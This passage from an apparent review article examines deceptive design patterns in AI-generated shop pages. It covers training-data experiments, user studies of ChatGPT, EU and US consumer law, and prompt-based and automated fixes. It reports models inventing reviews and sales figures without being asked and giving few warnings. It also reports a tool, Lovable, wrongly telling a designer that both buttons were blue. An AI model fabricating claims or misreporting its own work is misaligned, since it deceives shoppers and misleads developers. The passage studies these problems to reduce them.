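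These studies observe what models produce and can only infer where it came from. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) changed the training data. They used Semgrep, a program that searches code for known faults, to check about 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, a public collection of code. Semgrep flagged 4.98% of the functions for problems such as security flaws.

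The researchers trained a small model, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, further on all of these functions and had it write 551,641 new ones. Semgrep flagged 5.85% of them. The researchers then started again from the original model, leaving out every training function that Semgrep had flagged or that contained a syntax error. Semgrep flagged 2.16% of the functions the second version wrote, a reduction of 63%, and they worked about as well as the first version's.

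The study is good evidence that models learn bad habits from examples. The model also produced faults at close to the rate in its training data, as expected if it was copying them. But the remaining 2.16% must have had another source. The model had already learned from two trillion tokens before the experiment began, and cleaning the later data couldn't undo that. Semgrep both selected the bad examples and graded the results, so the study shows a reduction only in faults that Semgrep can recognise.

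Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on deceptive patterns. He et al. reviewed 114 papers on flaws in training data and in generated code, and found that few isolate one property of the data while keeping everything else constant. Most of the links they collected between data and code flaws concern whether the code works correctly. They also point out that nobody can reliably trace an output to its source when companies don't disclose their training data. For ChatGPT, Gemini and the other commercial models in the web studies, outsiders therefore can't settle the question by looking for the original pages.

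### Uniform websites and the next round of training

A model's tendency to fill in details that a request leaves out matters more when many sites get the same details. In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyse how websites could become more alike as people without coding skills build them by describing what they want. They reviewed 63 academic and informal sources and tried six tools. A typical request specifies a mood or a purpose, so the model has to choose the layout, the colours and much of the content. Of the six tools, only Replit asked for a specification when the request was too short.

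In one of their examples, the models designed a page for Japan, where many websites pack a lot of information onto the screen. The models produced a sparse layout and justified it as a Japanese cultural preference. They followed their default instead of local practice, and their explanation was wrong. Similarly, a model's default shop design may differ from the shops its user knows, and its rationale for a deceptive button may sound sensible without being true.

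Shin and colleagues argue that convenience makes this worse, because people tend to accept a finished page that looks good. Their paper analyzes risks, so it doesn't measure how similar generated sites are or how often their shared features are deceptive. But if a shared default includes an oversized "Join" button, the button will spread with the rest of the layout.

Generated pages could also end up in the training data of later models. Whether this increases the share of deceptive pages depends on whether models merely match what they have seen or exaggerate it. Suppose that a share $h$ of human-made pages contains a pattern, that models write a share $s$ of all pages, and that generated pages contain the pattern $a$ times as often as the training data does. If every page counts equally in training, the share $f$ in the data eventually settles where

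$$f = (1-s)\,h + s\,a\,f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f = \frac{(1-s)\,h}{1-s\,a}$$

as long as $s\,a$ is below 1 and no share exceeds 100%. Take $h = 10\%$ and $s = 40\%$. If models only match their data ($a = 1$), the share stays at 10%, however many rounds of training follow. If they double it ($a = 2$), the share rises to 30%.

Nobody knows $a$ for deceptive patterns. In the Python experiment it was about 1.2 for faulty code. Dividing the audit's 55.8% by the crawl's 11% would give a much higher value, but the result would be meaningless because the two studies counted different patterns and used different units of analysis.

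The loop can also break if a generated page is never published, isn't collected, or is filtered out before the next model is trained. In the security study, just over 11% of the AI-built applications were publicly deployed. Model developers also remove duplicates and low-quality pages before training, which might exclude many near-identical generated shops.

The crawl used a list of shops from August 2018, before language models wrote web pages for the public. Anyone who repeats it today will find a mixture of human and generated pages, so a comparison with human designers needs archived pages or new ones that people demonstrably made themselves.

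### Experiments that would separate the routes

The easiest useful experiment would repeat the larger audit's baseline condition without the instruction to resemble a real shop. With 360 new components, the same number as before, researchers would have about a four in five chance of detecting a drop of ten percentage points in the rate of deceptive patterns. A large drop would mean that much of the apparent default behavior was a response to that instruction. Researchers should also test the invitation to add elements separately, since either instruction could have an effect without the other.

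Researchers could give human designers the same brief as the models, with its descriptions of single components, ban on JavaScript and request for a rationale. Annotators wouldn't know who had made each component. If the designers also produced many bright buttons and few reviews, the method would explain most of the contrast with the crawl. If they used much less emphasis, that would be the first direct evidence that people are more selective.

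To find out when the habit arises, researchers could compare a base model, which has only been through pretraining, with the version of the same model that has also had preference training. Since base models mainly continue text, researchers could give both versions an unfinished checkbox:

```html
<!-- Checkout page for a shoe shop -->
<label>
  <input type="checkbox" name="newsletter"
```

They would let each version complete the page many times and count how often it adds `checked`. Then they would change the comment in the first line to mention that the shop wants more subscribers, and count again. The effect of the goal is

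$$\Delta = P(\text{checked} \mid \text{code with goal}) - P(\text{checked} \mid \text{code without goal})$$

If a base model often ticks the box when the prompt gives no goal, it probably learned to do so from existing pages. A large $\Delta$ in the base model would mean that it had already learned to connect the goal with the tactic during pretraining, possibly from marketing advice. If the box became more likely to start ticked only after preference training, that stage should be investigated, because cleaning up shop pages in the pretraining data would not address the cause.

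An experiment with filtered data could separate the effect of shop pages from that of marketing advice. Researchers would train four copies of a small open model: one on all the data, one without shop pages that contain deceptive patterns, one without marketing advice, and one without either. They would have to replace the removed shop pages with clean ones, because otherwise the training data would also contain fewer shop pages. They would also have to filter the data from the start of pretraining, since the Python experiment shows how much can survive from earlier data when only the later data is clean. The hardest part would be finding the deceptive pages, as the detector that Mehta and colleagues trained did worst on visual emphasis.

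Giving a model an unusual goal could show whether it applies a fixed set of sales tactics or works out what would help. For example, researchers could ask for a page that gets more customers to read the returns policy before they buy, a goal few marketing guides cover. A model that still adds a discount and a countdown timer is probably repeating standard advice, while one that shortens the policy and moves it next to the price is responding to the goal.

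Omissions need a different count, in which annotators record everything missing from a component, including things the shop needs, such as a discount code field or a pay button. If models leave these out as often as they leave out close buttons and privacy links, a general tendency to omit things is the simpler explanation. If they nearly always include the pay button but often leave out the close button, they have learned to treat the pay button as essential and the close button as optional.

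## Missing warnings, users' judgments and legal responsibility

A developer can delete a deceptive pattern before the page goes online, but only after noticing it. Krauß and colleagues therefore checked whether ChatGPT's responses included warnings about possible problems. Two of the researchers read the complete chat histories, including the comments in the code, and found no warning in 16 of the 20 conversations.

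### Four hints in 20 conversations

ChatGPT gave plenty of other advice. The researchers counted 28 remarks about improving the code and 11 about improving the design.

Three conversations contained faint hints of a warning. In session 112, ChatGPT suggested changing the invented reviews to reflect "actual customer feedback if available". In session 41, it invited the participant to adjust the items and prices, which a generous reader could take as a reminder that they were placeholders. In session 130, it mentioned in brackets that the loyalty points were imaginary, but didn't explain what would happen if they stayed that way.

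Only in session 29 did ChatGPT caution the participant about how customers might react. It suggested ticking the newsletter box in advance and added that this "needs to be handled carefully to avoid negative reactions". (The paper's abstract ignores this remark and reports no warnings at all.)

These hints would not have helped a developer much. "If available" implies that a shop without real reviews can keep the invented ones. The caution in session 29 was about annoying customers, which a shop can avoid by making the ticked box harder to notice. Krauß and colleagues point out that such remarks could even encourage developers to manipulate customers more subtly.

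Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a much clearer warning in response to the prompts from session 26. It described its own changes as "several aggressive tactics" and told the user to consider legal compliance, ethics, long-term effects and visitors' experience. The researchers found no other explicit warning like this in the five Claude sessions, and none in the five Gemini sessions. One warning in five sessions is too little to show that Claude was more careful than ChatGPT. The warning also came with the finished page, so a user could ignore it and publish anyway.

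### What the developer learns and the shopper doesn't

ChatGPT often named the psychological effect a change was meant to have, which arguably already counts as disclosure. A developer who reads that a message should create a fear of missing out knows what the message is for and can reject it. ChatGPT's explanations to the participants were fairly open in that sense, so the phrase "Without Warning" in the paper's title seems too harsh for some of the conversations.

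But ChatGPT presented the levers as advantages. For example, it called discounts and similar rewards "a powerful motivator for customers". Its explanations also tended to leave out whether a claim was true. When it justified the claim of 10,000 sales, the researchers found no remark in that conversation that it had made the number up. The participants could work this out because they knew the shop didn't exist, but the owner of a real shop who receives the page from a developer might not realize it.

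Shoppers learn even less than the developer, because they see the sales figure without the explanation. A note on the page saying the figure was invented would ruin its effect. Explaining a persuasive technique to the developer therefore helps shoppers only if the developer acts on the explanation, though it does make it harder for the developer to claim ignorance later.

### Satisfied developers with few concerns

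After handing in their pages, the participants answered open questions about them. Seventeen of the 20 were satisfied or very satisfied, one was neutral and two were dissatisfied. The participants mostly judged how the page looked, whether it worked and how well ChatGPT had done. The two dissatisfied participants complained about a dated look and broken features. One very satisfied participant doubted that anyone could do more to manipulate customers into signing up, and meant this as praise.

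The researchers then asked directly about the morality of the design. Nine participants rated it positively, five neutrally and six negatively. Two of the six gave reasons that the researchers couldn't interpret. The other four raised relevant concerns:

- Two objected to invented reviews or ratings.
- One thought that the page tried to trick customers into subscribing and made it very hard to decline.
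- One called the page good for business but said that it created unneeded urgency.

Some participants who gave positive ratings had also noticed problems. One considered it legitimate to favour The Schu, "although the one I developed invents fake reviews". Another approved of the page only if the shop honoured the advertised prices and discounts. At least six participants therefore noticed something that could mislead customers, but only four objected.

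Experience with deceptive design made no visible difference to whether participants raised a concern. One of the five who rated themselves at least competent did so, as did three of the 15 with less experience, which is one in five in both groups.

ChatGPT's hints don't seem to have worked either. None of the four people who received one was among the four who raised concerns. With such small numbers, this would happen by chance more than a third of the time, so it doesn't show that hints are useless. The participant who noticed the unneeded urgency was in session 26, where ChatGPT gave no warning. The same prompts later led Claude to warn about ethics and the law.

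Seventeen participants held the person who wrote the prompts responsible for the consequences of the design. Two blamed the shop owner, whose orders the developer was following, and one gave an unusable answer. One of the 17 would also hold ChatGPT responsible for unsatisfactory designs. The paper's discussion section mentions a minority who blamed the AI or its developers, but only this one person did so in the reported answers, and nobody held OpenAI responsible.

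Participants disagreed much more about who had created the page. Eight named ChatGPT, seven named themselves and four named both. Only three people didn't hold the prompter responsible for the result, so at least five of the eight who named ChatGPT did.

Krauß and colleagues suspect that participants were less concerned because the task was fictitious. The questions didn't ask them to imagine a real shop, and some might have been more careful if the site had carried their own name. But real work also brings pressure not to object. The researchers cite interviews by Nelissen and Funk in which designers said that clients wouldn't change their minds or that designers had to follow their employer's instructions. It is therefore hard to say whether developers in a real job would raise more concerns or fewer.

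### Which patterns consumer law already covers

Krauß and colleagues write that several patterns, especially the invented reviews, violated European law. Generating the pages didn't break consumer law because they stayed offline, but a shop that published them unchanged could break several rules.

The most important EU rules are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, whose first annex lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The directive covers every type of trader, including those outside the EU who target consumers there, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace it. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair and deceptive practices, along with more specific rules.

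| Pattern on a generated page | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Invented review | Always unfair, under the directive's annex | Illegal under an FTC rule of 2024 |
| False deadline | Always unfair if meant to rush the customer | Deceptive under Section 5 |
| False low-stock claim | Misleading if it is likely to affect a purchase | Deceptive under Section 5 |
| Preselected newsletter box | No valid consent under data protection law | Federal law requires a way to opt out of marketing emails, but no prior consent |
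| Preselected paid extra | The customer can reclaim the money | May be unfair or deceptive under Section 5 |
| Bright "Join" button | No specific ban; depends on the effect | No specific ban; depends on the effect |

The false claims carry the clearest legal risk. Testimonials, limited-time messages and countdown timers account for 24 of the 101 instances on ChatGPT's final pages. A shop owner can make a deadline true by ending the offer on time, but can't make an invented review true. The EU annex has included false reviews since 2022, and the FTC mentioned AI-generated reviews when it announced its own rule.

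The newsletter box falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a clear affirmative act for consent. Its recital 32 rules out silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in 2019 in a case about cookies on a lottery site run by the company Planet49. ChatGPT's advice in session 29 to handle such a box carefully was therefore misleading for a European shop, because a pre-ticked box is not valid consent however carefully the shop handles it.

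Under an exception in the EU's ePrivacy rules, a shop may email customers about its own similar products without prior consent if it gave them an easy chance to refuse when it collected their email addresses, such as at checkout, and does so again in every message. A shoe shop may therefore be able to send a buyer some newsletters lawfully, but it would be relying on this exception rather than on the box.

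Visual emphasis is much harder to judge. A large, colourful button is illegal in the EU only if it distorts customers' decisions enough to meet the general test, and that depends on the whole page. Most of the deceptive patterns in the component audit were interface interference, so the share of components with a deceptive pattern is a poor measure of how many would be illegal.

Emphasis can still matter in court when it hides a cost. In January 2026 the FTC accused JustAnswer, a question-and-answer service, of advertising access for $1 to $5 while charging up to $125 a month. The FTC alleged that the subscription fee appeared in smaller type than the surrounding text, between the card-detail fields and the confirmation button (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*).

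### From online platforms to every shop

Much of the research on deceptive patterns, including the ChatGPT study, uses the definition in the EU's Digital Services Act. But Article 25 of the Act bans these patterns only on online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, which publish material supplied by their users. The ban therefore wouldn't apply to most of the generated pages, such as one for a shop that sells sneakers from its own stock.

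Even on a marketplace, the Digital Services Act's ban may not cover many deceptive patterns. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 25 excludes practices already covered by the GDPR or the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. Consumer law therefore applies to an invented review on a shoe shop's page, regardless of what the Digital Services Act adds for platforms.

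The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would close this gap. Article 10 would prohibit any trader from designing or running an online interface in a way that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distorts their economic behaviour. Because the test is the likely effect, the ban would cover a deceptive page written by a model even if nobody intended to trick customers.

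The proposal also lists designs that would be illegal in all circumstances. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Euronews counted ten, including false low-stock claims, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. All three resemble patterns on the pages ChatGPT made. Shops would have to let customers cancel subscriptions online in a few clicks, and a free trial could become a paid plan only if the customer actively accepted.

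The Commission could add new designs to this list without a new law, which might help if models start to produce patterns that no existing list contains. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the power to update the list but want it to cover unfair practices offline as well. They also leave open whether the proposal would protect consumers well enough when AI agents are involved.

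None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions, and the rules would not apply until 12 months after they enter into force. The Commission could then fine a trader up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU.

### Cancelling a subscription in the United States

Cancellation pages were among the worst in the component audit, and some offered only a pause.

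The main federal law on online subscriptions that continue until the customer objects is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. As Rijo summarises it, a seller must disclose the important terms before taking billing details, get express informed consent to the charge, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. A page that offers only a pause would probably fail the last requirement unless the shop had another easy way to cancel. It is less clear whether a page with a working "Cancel" link and a much brighter "Keep Membership" button would fail it.

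In October 2024 the FTC adopted a stricter rule, known as "click-to-cancel", which would have required businesses to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. An appeals court struck it down on 8 July 2025, six days before businesses had to comply, because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. The court ruled only on procedure, so the FTC may still be able to adopt a similar rule.

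The FTC has restarted its rulemaking from the beginning. Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains that the ruling restored the original 1973 rule, which covers only plans in which a seller announces a delivery and sends it unless the customer declines, as book clubs used to do. In its March 2026 notice, the FTC proposed no draft text and asked whether a new rule is needed, according to the legal site Regulatory Oversight (2026). The law firm Jones Day (2026) reported in May that the FTC has meanwhile continued to bring cases under Section 5 and the 2010 act.

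Local rules can be stricter than federal law. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). A shop owner who asks a model for a cancellation page could therefore need a different page for customers in New York City than federal law alone requires.

### A shop can be liable without meaning to deceive

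Article 11 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lets authorities and courts order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof of intention or negligence. A shop owner who publishes invented reviews can't avoid such an order by explaining that ChatGPT wrote them. The directive's annex does mention purpose in places, such as when it describes false time limits as a way to elicit an immediate decision. But a false deadline can also count as an ordinary misleading claim, which doesn't require that purpose.

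US law is similar. Under Section 5, the FTC has to show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision, but not that anyone meant to mislead them.

The trader's knowledge matters more for penalties. The FTC can seek civil penalties for violations of the US rule on reviews if the business knew it was breaking the rule or if the circumstances imply that it knew. A new shop with no customers would struggle to explain why it believed its positive customer reviews were real. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2023 that fines under the GDPR require an intentional or negligent infringement. An owner who never checked what the newsletter box did could easily count as negligent.

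The shop owner is therefore the first person at risk, whereas most participants in the ChatGPT study blamed whoever wrote the prompts. In a small shop, these may be the same person. If the owner hired a developer, the developer could be liable as well, since the EU directive's definition of a trader includes anyone acting on a trader's behalf. If the chat history shows that ChatGPT described a message as a way to create a fear of missing out, the developer could find it harder to claim not to have understood the message's purpose.

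The owner can lose money even if no authority gets involved. Customers may hold the shop to the free shipping and satisfaction guarantees that ChatGPT proposed, once these promises are on the page.

### What the model's maker has to do

The company that made the model has much lighter duties under consumer law. OpenAI doesn't sell the shoes or run the shop, and supplying a general tool is normally too indirectly connected to the sale to count as part of the shop's commercial practice. The proposed Digital Fairness Act refers to traders who design interfaces as well as those who operate them. It is uncertain whether that could include a company whose model designs a page for someone else's shop.

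The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, but only where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Overpaying for a pair of sneakers would rarely meet that threshold. The Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to document their models and publish a summary of the training data, but it doesn't specifically require them to warn a developer about an invented review.

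In the United States, the closest precedent ended in the toolmaker's favour. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which makes an AI writing tool, of giving its subscribers the means to deceive people. The tool had an option for writing reviews, and according to the FTC it added specific details unrelated to what the user had entered. Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering the option. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, saying the complaint hadn't met the legal requirements and the order burdened AI innovation. A case against a general chatbot would be even harder, since reviews are a tiny part of what it writes. But Rytr's subscribers had asked for reviews, while the participants in the ChatGPT study had only asked for more sales.

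Product liability probably won't help shoppers much either. New EU rules treat software as a product if it comes onto the market after 9 December 2026. They cover injuries and damage to property or data, but not money a customer wasted because of a false claim.

Providers' own policies go further than the law in some respects, but they mainly bind users. In 2024, Krauß and colleagues quoted OpenAI's usage policies, under which people must not "misuse our platform to cause harm by intentionally deceiving or misleading others", including through false reviews and comments. The researchers concluded that several of the generated designs directly violated this policy.

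It is doubtful that the participants violated the policy, because it refers to intentional deception and their prompts asked only for better business results. OpenAI's own product, ChatGPT, wrote the false reviews without being asked, although OpenAI prohibited users from generating such material. A participant who noticed the reviews and published them anyway would have a much weaker defence. OpenAI could suspend that person's account, but a customer who bought the shoes because of the reviews would have to seek redress from the shop.

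## How well prompts and automatic corrections reduce the patterns

Chen and colleagues tested whether adding a few lines to the system prompt could prevent deceptive patterns. The best of three new instructions lowered the share of components with a deceptive pattern from 54.2% to 38.9%, but the experiment was too small to rule out chance. In *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) asked a model to repair existing pages instead. With detailed instructions, it made 91% of the deceptive designs less manipulative, although it sometimes invented facts.

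### Three instructions against deception

Chen and colleagues generated 216 new components with Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, the models with the highest and lowest rates in their first audit. They chose six page parts: deal banners and membership sign-ups from the top of the earlier ranking, featured products and user ratings from the middle, and order tracking and search from the bottom. Each model built each part six times under each of three instructions:

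- One sentence told the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative design patterns.
- A definition listed six things the design should not do, such as hiding important information or exploiting people's biases. It paraphrased the five strategies in the classification.
- Twelve rules named human values, including privacy, informed consent, autonomy, and helping users "feel calm and in control".

For comparison, the researchers reused the matching components from the first audit.

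| Instruction | With a pattern (of 72) | Share | Gemini (of 36) | DeepSeek (of 36) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No stated interest | 39 | 54.2% | 22 | 17 |
| Seven usability rules | 41 | 56.9% | 19 | 22 |
| Avoid deception | 35 | 48.6% | 17 | 18 |
| Six-rule definition | 33 | 45.8% | 16 | 17 |
| Twelve human values | 28 | 38.9% | 11 | 17 |

A test of all five versions together gave $p = 0.21$, so the differences could easily be due to chance.

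Comparing only the values with no instruction gives a stronger result. With $\bar p = 67/144 \approx 0.465$ as the combined share,

$$z = \frac{39/72 - 28/72}{\sqrt{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{72}+\frac{1}{72}\right)}} \approx \frac{0.153}{0.083} \approx 1.84$$

and $p$ is about 0.07. This still misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and the comparison singles out the best of three instructions. Correcting for three comparisons would lower the threshold to about 0.017. The data are compatible with anything from a drop of 31 percentage points to a rise of about one.

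Chen and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the prompts "successfully reduced deceptive designs". That conclusion is too strong, though the values may well have helped. A third of the components were search bars and tracking pages, which rarely had a pattern to remove. A study with about 165 components per instruction would have a four in five chance of detecting a drop of this size.

### Only Gemini improved

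Gemini accounts for the entire difference between the values instruction and no instruction. Its count fell from 22 to 11, while DeepSeek's stayed at 17. For Gemini alone, $p$ is about 0.009, slightly above the significance threshold of 0.0083 for six comparisons (three instructions on two models).

Even this result may slightly overstate the improvement. The researchers picked Gemini because it had the highest rate in the first audit, then used components from that audit as its baseline. As with the ChatGPT sessions picked for their high counts, part of the drop may be due to chance. Generating another 72 components with no stated interest as a new baseline would have solved this problem.

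DeepSeek had plenty of patterns left to remove, so its low overall rate doesn't explain why it failed to improve. A company whose prompt works with one model should test it on another before switching.

### Less colour, as much social pressure

The new instructions mainly reduced interface interference and forced action. With the values, interface interference fell from 43 instances to 26 and forced action from 15 to six. Social engineering stayed at 11. With the definition, it rose to 12, even though one of the six rules prohibited exploiting biases and social norms.

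The number of deceptive pattern instances fell from 69 to 44 with the definition and to 45 with the values. The values left more components with no deceptive patterns, however, because the remaining instances were concentrated in fewer components.

Chen and colleagues suggest that models may associate deceptive design more closely with interface interference and forced action than with social pressure. They propose checking this by converting a model's intermediate calculations into word predictions, which would show whether words related to deception become more likely as the model writes a page. A simpler possibility is that a deal banner needs a sales pitch, so the model keeps the pitch and tones down the colours.

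Some of the reduction may also be only in the design rationales, because a model told to avoid manipulation may describe the same button in more innocent terms.

The values did change some designs, however. Models cited informed consent when they labelled a product card's button "View Details" instead of "Buy Now", and calmness when they chose neutral colours. The button change is not clearly an improvement for a customer who has already decided to buy. The values also included a requirement to explain clearly what personal data the shop collects, which the other instructions barely mentioned. Part of the values' advantage may therefore come from this requirement, which any checklist could include.

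### Why usability rules did not help

Models given the seven usability rules produced slightly more components with a deceptive pattern than models given no instruction, and Chen and colleagues found more visually prominent elements. As in the first audit, rules about visibility and efficiency could also justify steering customers. A preselected box, for example, saves the customer a click. Chen and colleagues suspect that models fall back on familiar designs when a rule is vague.

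Other evidence suggests that some usability requests do help. Ye, Hu and colleagues, in *When Designers Meet GenAI*, collected 127 prompts from professional designers for privacy-related tasks such as cookie banners and account deletion. They removed one sentence at a time and ran each version five times in Figma Make, a tool that builds interfaces from descriptions. One designer had asked for a sign-up form that was "clear, minimal, and easy to complete". Two of the five forms generated with that sentence had a preselected newsletter box, compared with all five generated without it.

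Five runs are too few to establish the effect of one sentence, since chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six. But across all the prompts, removing a sentence made deceptive patterns more common in 26 cases and less common in four, so some of the sentences probably helped. Asking for a minimal page may work better than asking for visible functions because it gives the model less to emphasise.

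More than half of the 26 sentences simply described the design in more detail. One asked for a data request process "with a confirmation step and a download option", and Figma Make put the process on one page, compared with four pages without that sentence. Detailed requests leave the model fewer decisions, but they help only people who already know what a fair design should contain.

### Repairing a finished page

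Schäfer and colleagues intended their method for shoppers. A browser extension could use it to rewrite a manipulative page before the shopper sees it, much as an ad blocker removes ads. Developers could also use the method to check generated pages before publishing them.

The researchers built 26 test designs, from single cookie banners to whole pages. Five were fair, and the others contained one or more of seven patterns, including countdown timers, trick questions and refusal options worded to make users feel guilty. They gave GPT-4o the code with the request "Make that less manipulative", then fed each answer back with the same request until they had ten redesigns. They repeated this process five times for each design.

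The short request caused several recurring errors, so the researchers wrote a longer prompt with 12 rules. The rules told GPT-4o, for example, never to change facts, never to grey out a working button, and to give two buttons of equal rank the same design. The researchers used the long prompt in the first round and the short request in later rounds. The two versions produced 2,600 redesigns in total.

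Two of the researchers rated the results of the short request together, and one rated those of the long prompt. The scale ran from 2 (manipulation fully removed) to −2 (a page that was far more manipulative, contained invented facts or had lost an essential function). Both versions scored best after three rounds, and the table gives their results for the deceptive designs at that point. Two of the short request's figures are calculated from the published totals.

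| Result after three rounds | Short request | Prompt with 12 rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Manipulation fully removed | 45% | 72% |
| Manipulation partly removed | 24% | 19% |
| Neither better nor worse | 13% | 5% |
| Slightly worse | 2% | 1% |
| Broken, false or much worse | 16% | 3% |

As the table shows, accounts of this experiment differ so much because they use results from different prompts and count different outcomes as success. Chen and colleagues cite 45%, the rate of full removal with the short request. The headline figure of 91% is for the longer prompt and combines full removal (72%) with partial removal (19%). The figure of 96% also includes pages that stayed about as manipulative as before, so it measures how often the method did not make a page more manipulative.

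The longer prompt is probably better, but the improvement may be smaller on other pages. The researchers based the prompt's rules on mistakes GPT-4o had made with the same 26 designs, so they tested the prompt on the problems it was meant to solve. The different raters could also have affected the comparison.

### New errors in the corrected pages

GPT-4o sometimes replaced one deceptive pattern with another. Given the short request, it quickly removed wording that shamed people for declining, but it also tended to make one button look greyed out. In one trick question, it reversed the meaning of the text, so customers could choose the opposite of what they wanted.

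GPT-4o also changed one item's size from XXL to XL and told customers they could cancel a subscription at any time, which the original page hadn't said. The longer prompt had rules against inventing information, but this promise still occasionally appeared. For a shop owner, a false promise about cancelling could be a more serious problem than the button the model was meant to fix.

The short request also made many fair pages worse. After three rounds, only 44% were as good as before or better, although Schäfer and colleagues write that most rounds left fair designs intact. The longer prompt harmed a fair design only once. With either prompt, more rounds did not keep improving the pages, and whole pages got much worse in later rounds. A tool that applies such corrections should therefore stop early and show the developer what changed.

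The seven patterns all came from interface interference and social engineering. The researchers left out the other three strategies because a browser often can't fix them. For example, rewriting a page doesn't help if the shop's server refuses orders from customers without an account. A developer who controls the server can fix that, but the experiment doesn't show whether a model would do it reliably.

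Chen and colleagues adapted their one-sentence instruction from this work, but it reduced the number of deceptive components by only about 10%, from 39 to 35. Correcting a page may be easier than avoiding the patterns while writing it, because the model has a specific design to examine. However, the two experiments used different models, patterns and raters. Researchers could compare the methods fairly by asking the same models to correct the deceptive components from the audit, then having the same annotators label the results.

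### Safer defaults and warnings

Chen and colleagues want AI companies to build values such as autonomy, transparency and privacy into every request for an interface. The main advantage is that this would protect customers even when the developer has never heard of deceptive patterns. Ye and colleagues make a similar recommendation after testing Figma Make, Lovable and Vercel's V0. Between 63% and 66% of the designs from each tool had a deceptive pattern, and none of the tools had built-in protection against them.

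A default instruction to respect values such as autonomy would be easy to add, but the evidence for it comes from an experiment in which the values replaced the business rules in the system prompt. The researchers never tested the two together. A commercial shop builder may well ask for more sales and for autonomy in the same prompt, and nobody knows which instruction the model would follow. A company should test this first, before it relies on such a default.

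Chen and colleagues also suggest warnings for the riskiest types of page component, with a checklist for each. For example, a developer who requests a deal banner would be told to look for countdowns, time limits and missing prices. The four types they name (deal banners, membership sign-ups, membership cancellations and account creation) made up 27% of the components in the first audit but 43% of the deceptive ones. Warnings limited to these types would miss more than half of the deceptive components.

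It is also unclear whether developers would act on a warning. Thirteen of the 17 designers Ye and colleagues interviewed had never heard of dark patterns, and many considered the ones in their generated designs useful to both businesses and users. Since the name of a pattern alone may not persuade them, a warning can give a concrete reason to remove it, such as that a review is invented.

A third suggestion is for models to explain each design choice next to the element it affects. ChatGPT already explained many of its sales tactics, and most participants did not object. Explanations would be more useful if they also identified the claims the model had made up.

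### Automated checks

Lin proposes that design tools check generated pages for deceptive patterns automatically, including with "ethical unit tests". Programmers use unit tests to confirm that a piece of code does what it should. An ethical version could confirm that declining is as easy as accepting. This short script, an invented example, checks two such conditions in the browser:

```js
const join = document.querySelector("#join");
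const decline = document.querySelector("#decline");
const box = document.querySelector("[name=newsletter]");

console.assert(!box.checked, "Newsletter box is already ticked");
console.assert(
  getComputedStyle(join).backgroundColor ===
  getComputedStyle(decline).backgroundColor,
  "The buttons have different colours"
);
```

The first three lines find the two buttons and the newsletter box. The script then reports an error if the box starts ticked or the buttons differ in colour. `getComputedStyle` returns the colour the browser applies, which can differ from the one the code appears to set.

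Ye and colleagues found a case in which a designer asked Lovable for a cookie banner with buttons of the same colour. Lovable inspected its own code and reported that both were blue, but the "Decline" button was blue only in dark mode, and the page opened in light mode. Visitors saw a vivid blue "Accept" button beside a white "Decline" button. The researchers recommend checking the finished page as well as the code.

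A second language model could look for more patterns than such tests can, but without the shop's records it couldn't recognise an invented review either. A shop builder could avoid some of this problem by taking reviews and stock levels only from those records and leaving the space empty when the records contain none.

*DECEPTICON* (2025) provides some indirect evidence on how much a second model helps. It tested AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf and can fall for deceptive patterns. When a second model checked for the patterns, their effect on the agents fell by 28.6% on average. Giving the agents more information about the patterns helped only mildly. The checks worked less well on patterns that took several steps to avoid, even after the second model had identified them. A developer can delete such a pattern instead of working around it, so the 28.6% figure may not apply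 to generated pages.

### A score for severity

A count of patterns can't show whether a safeguard removes the worst ones or only the bright buttons. The severity weights that Lin proposes (0, 1, 3 or 5 for each pattern) are meant to correct this. Added up, they give a tool's score on a Deception Severity Index, which nobody has yet applied:

$$\text{DSI}_{\text{tool}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i \times s_i$$

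where $f_i$ is the number of patterns in severity tier $i$ and $s_i$ is the weight of that tier. The following invented example compares two tools that each made 50 designs.

| Type of pattern | Weight | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal worded to cause guilt | 1 | 30 | 5 |
| Registration required to see content | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Item slipped into the basket | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| **Score** | | **60** | **60** |

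The tools get the same score, although only Tool B charges people for things they didn't choose. If the highest weight were 10 instead of 5, Tool B would score 100 and look much worse. Lin doesn't derive the weights from measured harm. The scale is also ambiguous in important cases. An invented review might get one point as mild social engineering or five as a legal violation. Publishing the count for each tier beside the total would let readers apply their own weights.

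### Refusal and the loss of useful knowledge

The ChatGPT study makes the most drastic proposal. It recommends that AI companies treat deceptive design like tax evasion or scams, and use measures such as filtered training data and further training to stop models from providing it. As a long-term measure, it also proposes removing models' general knowledge of how to steer users.

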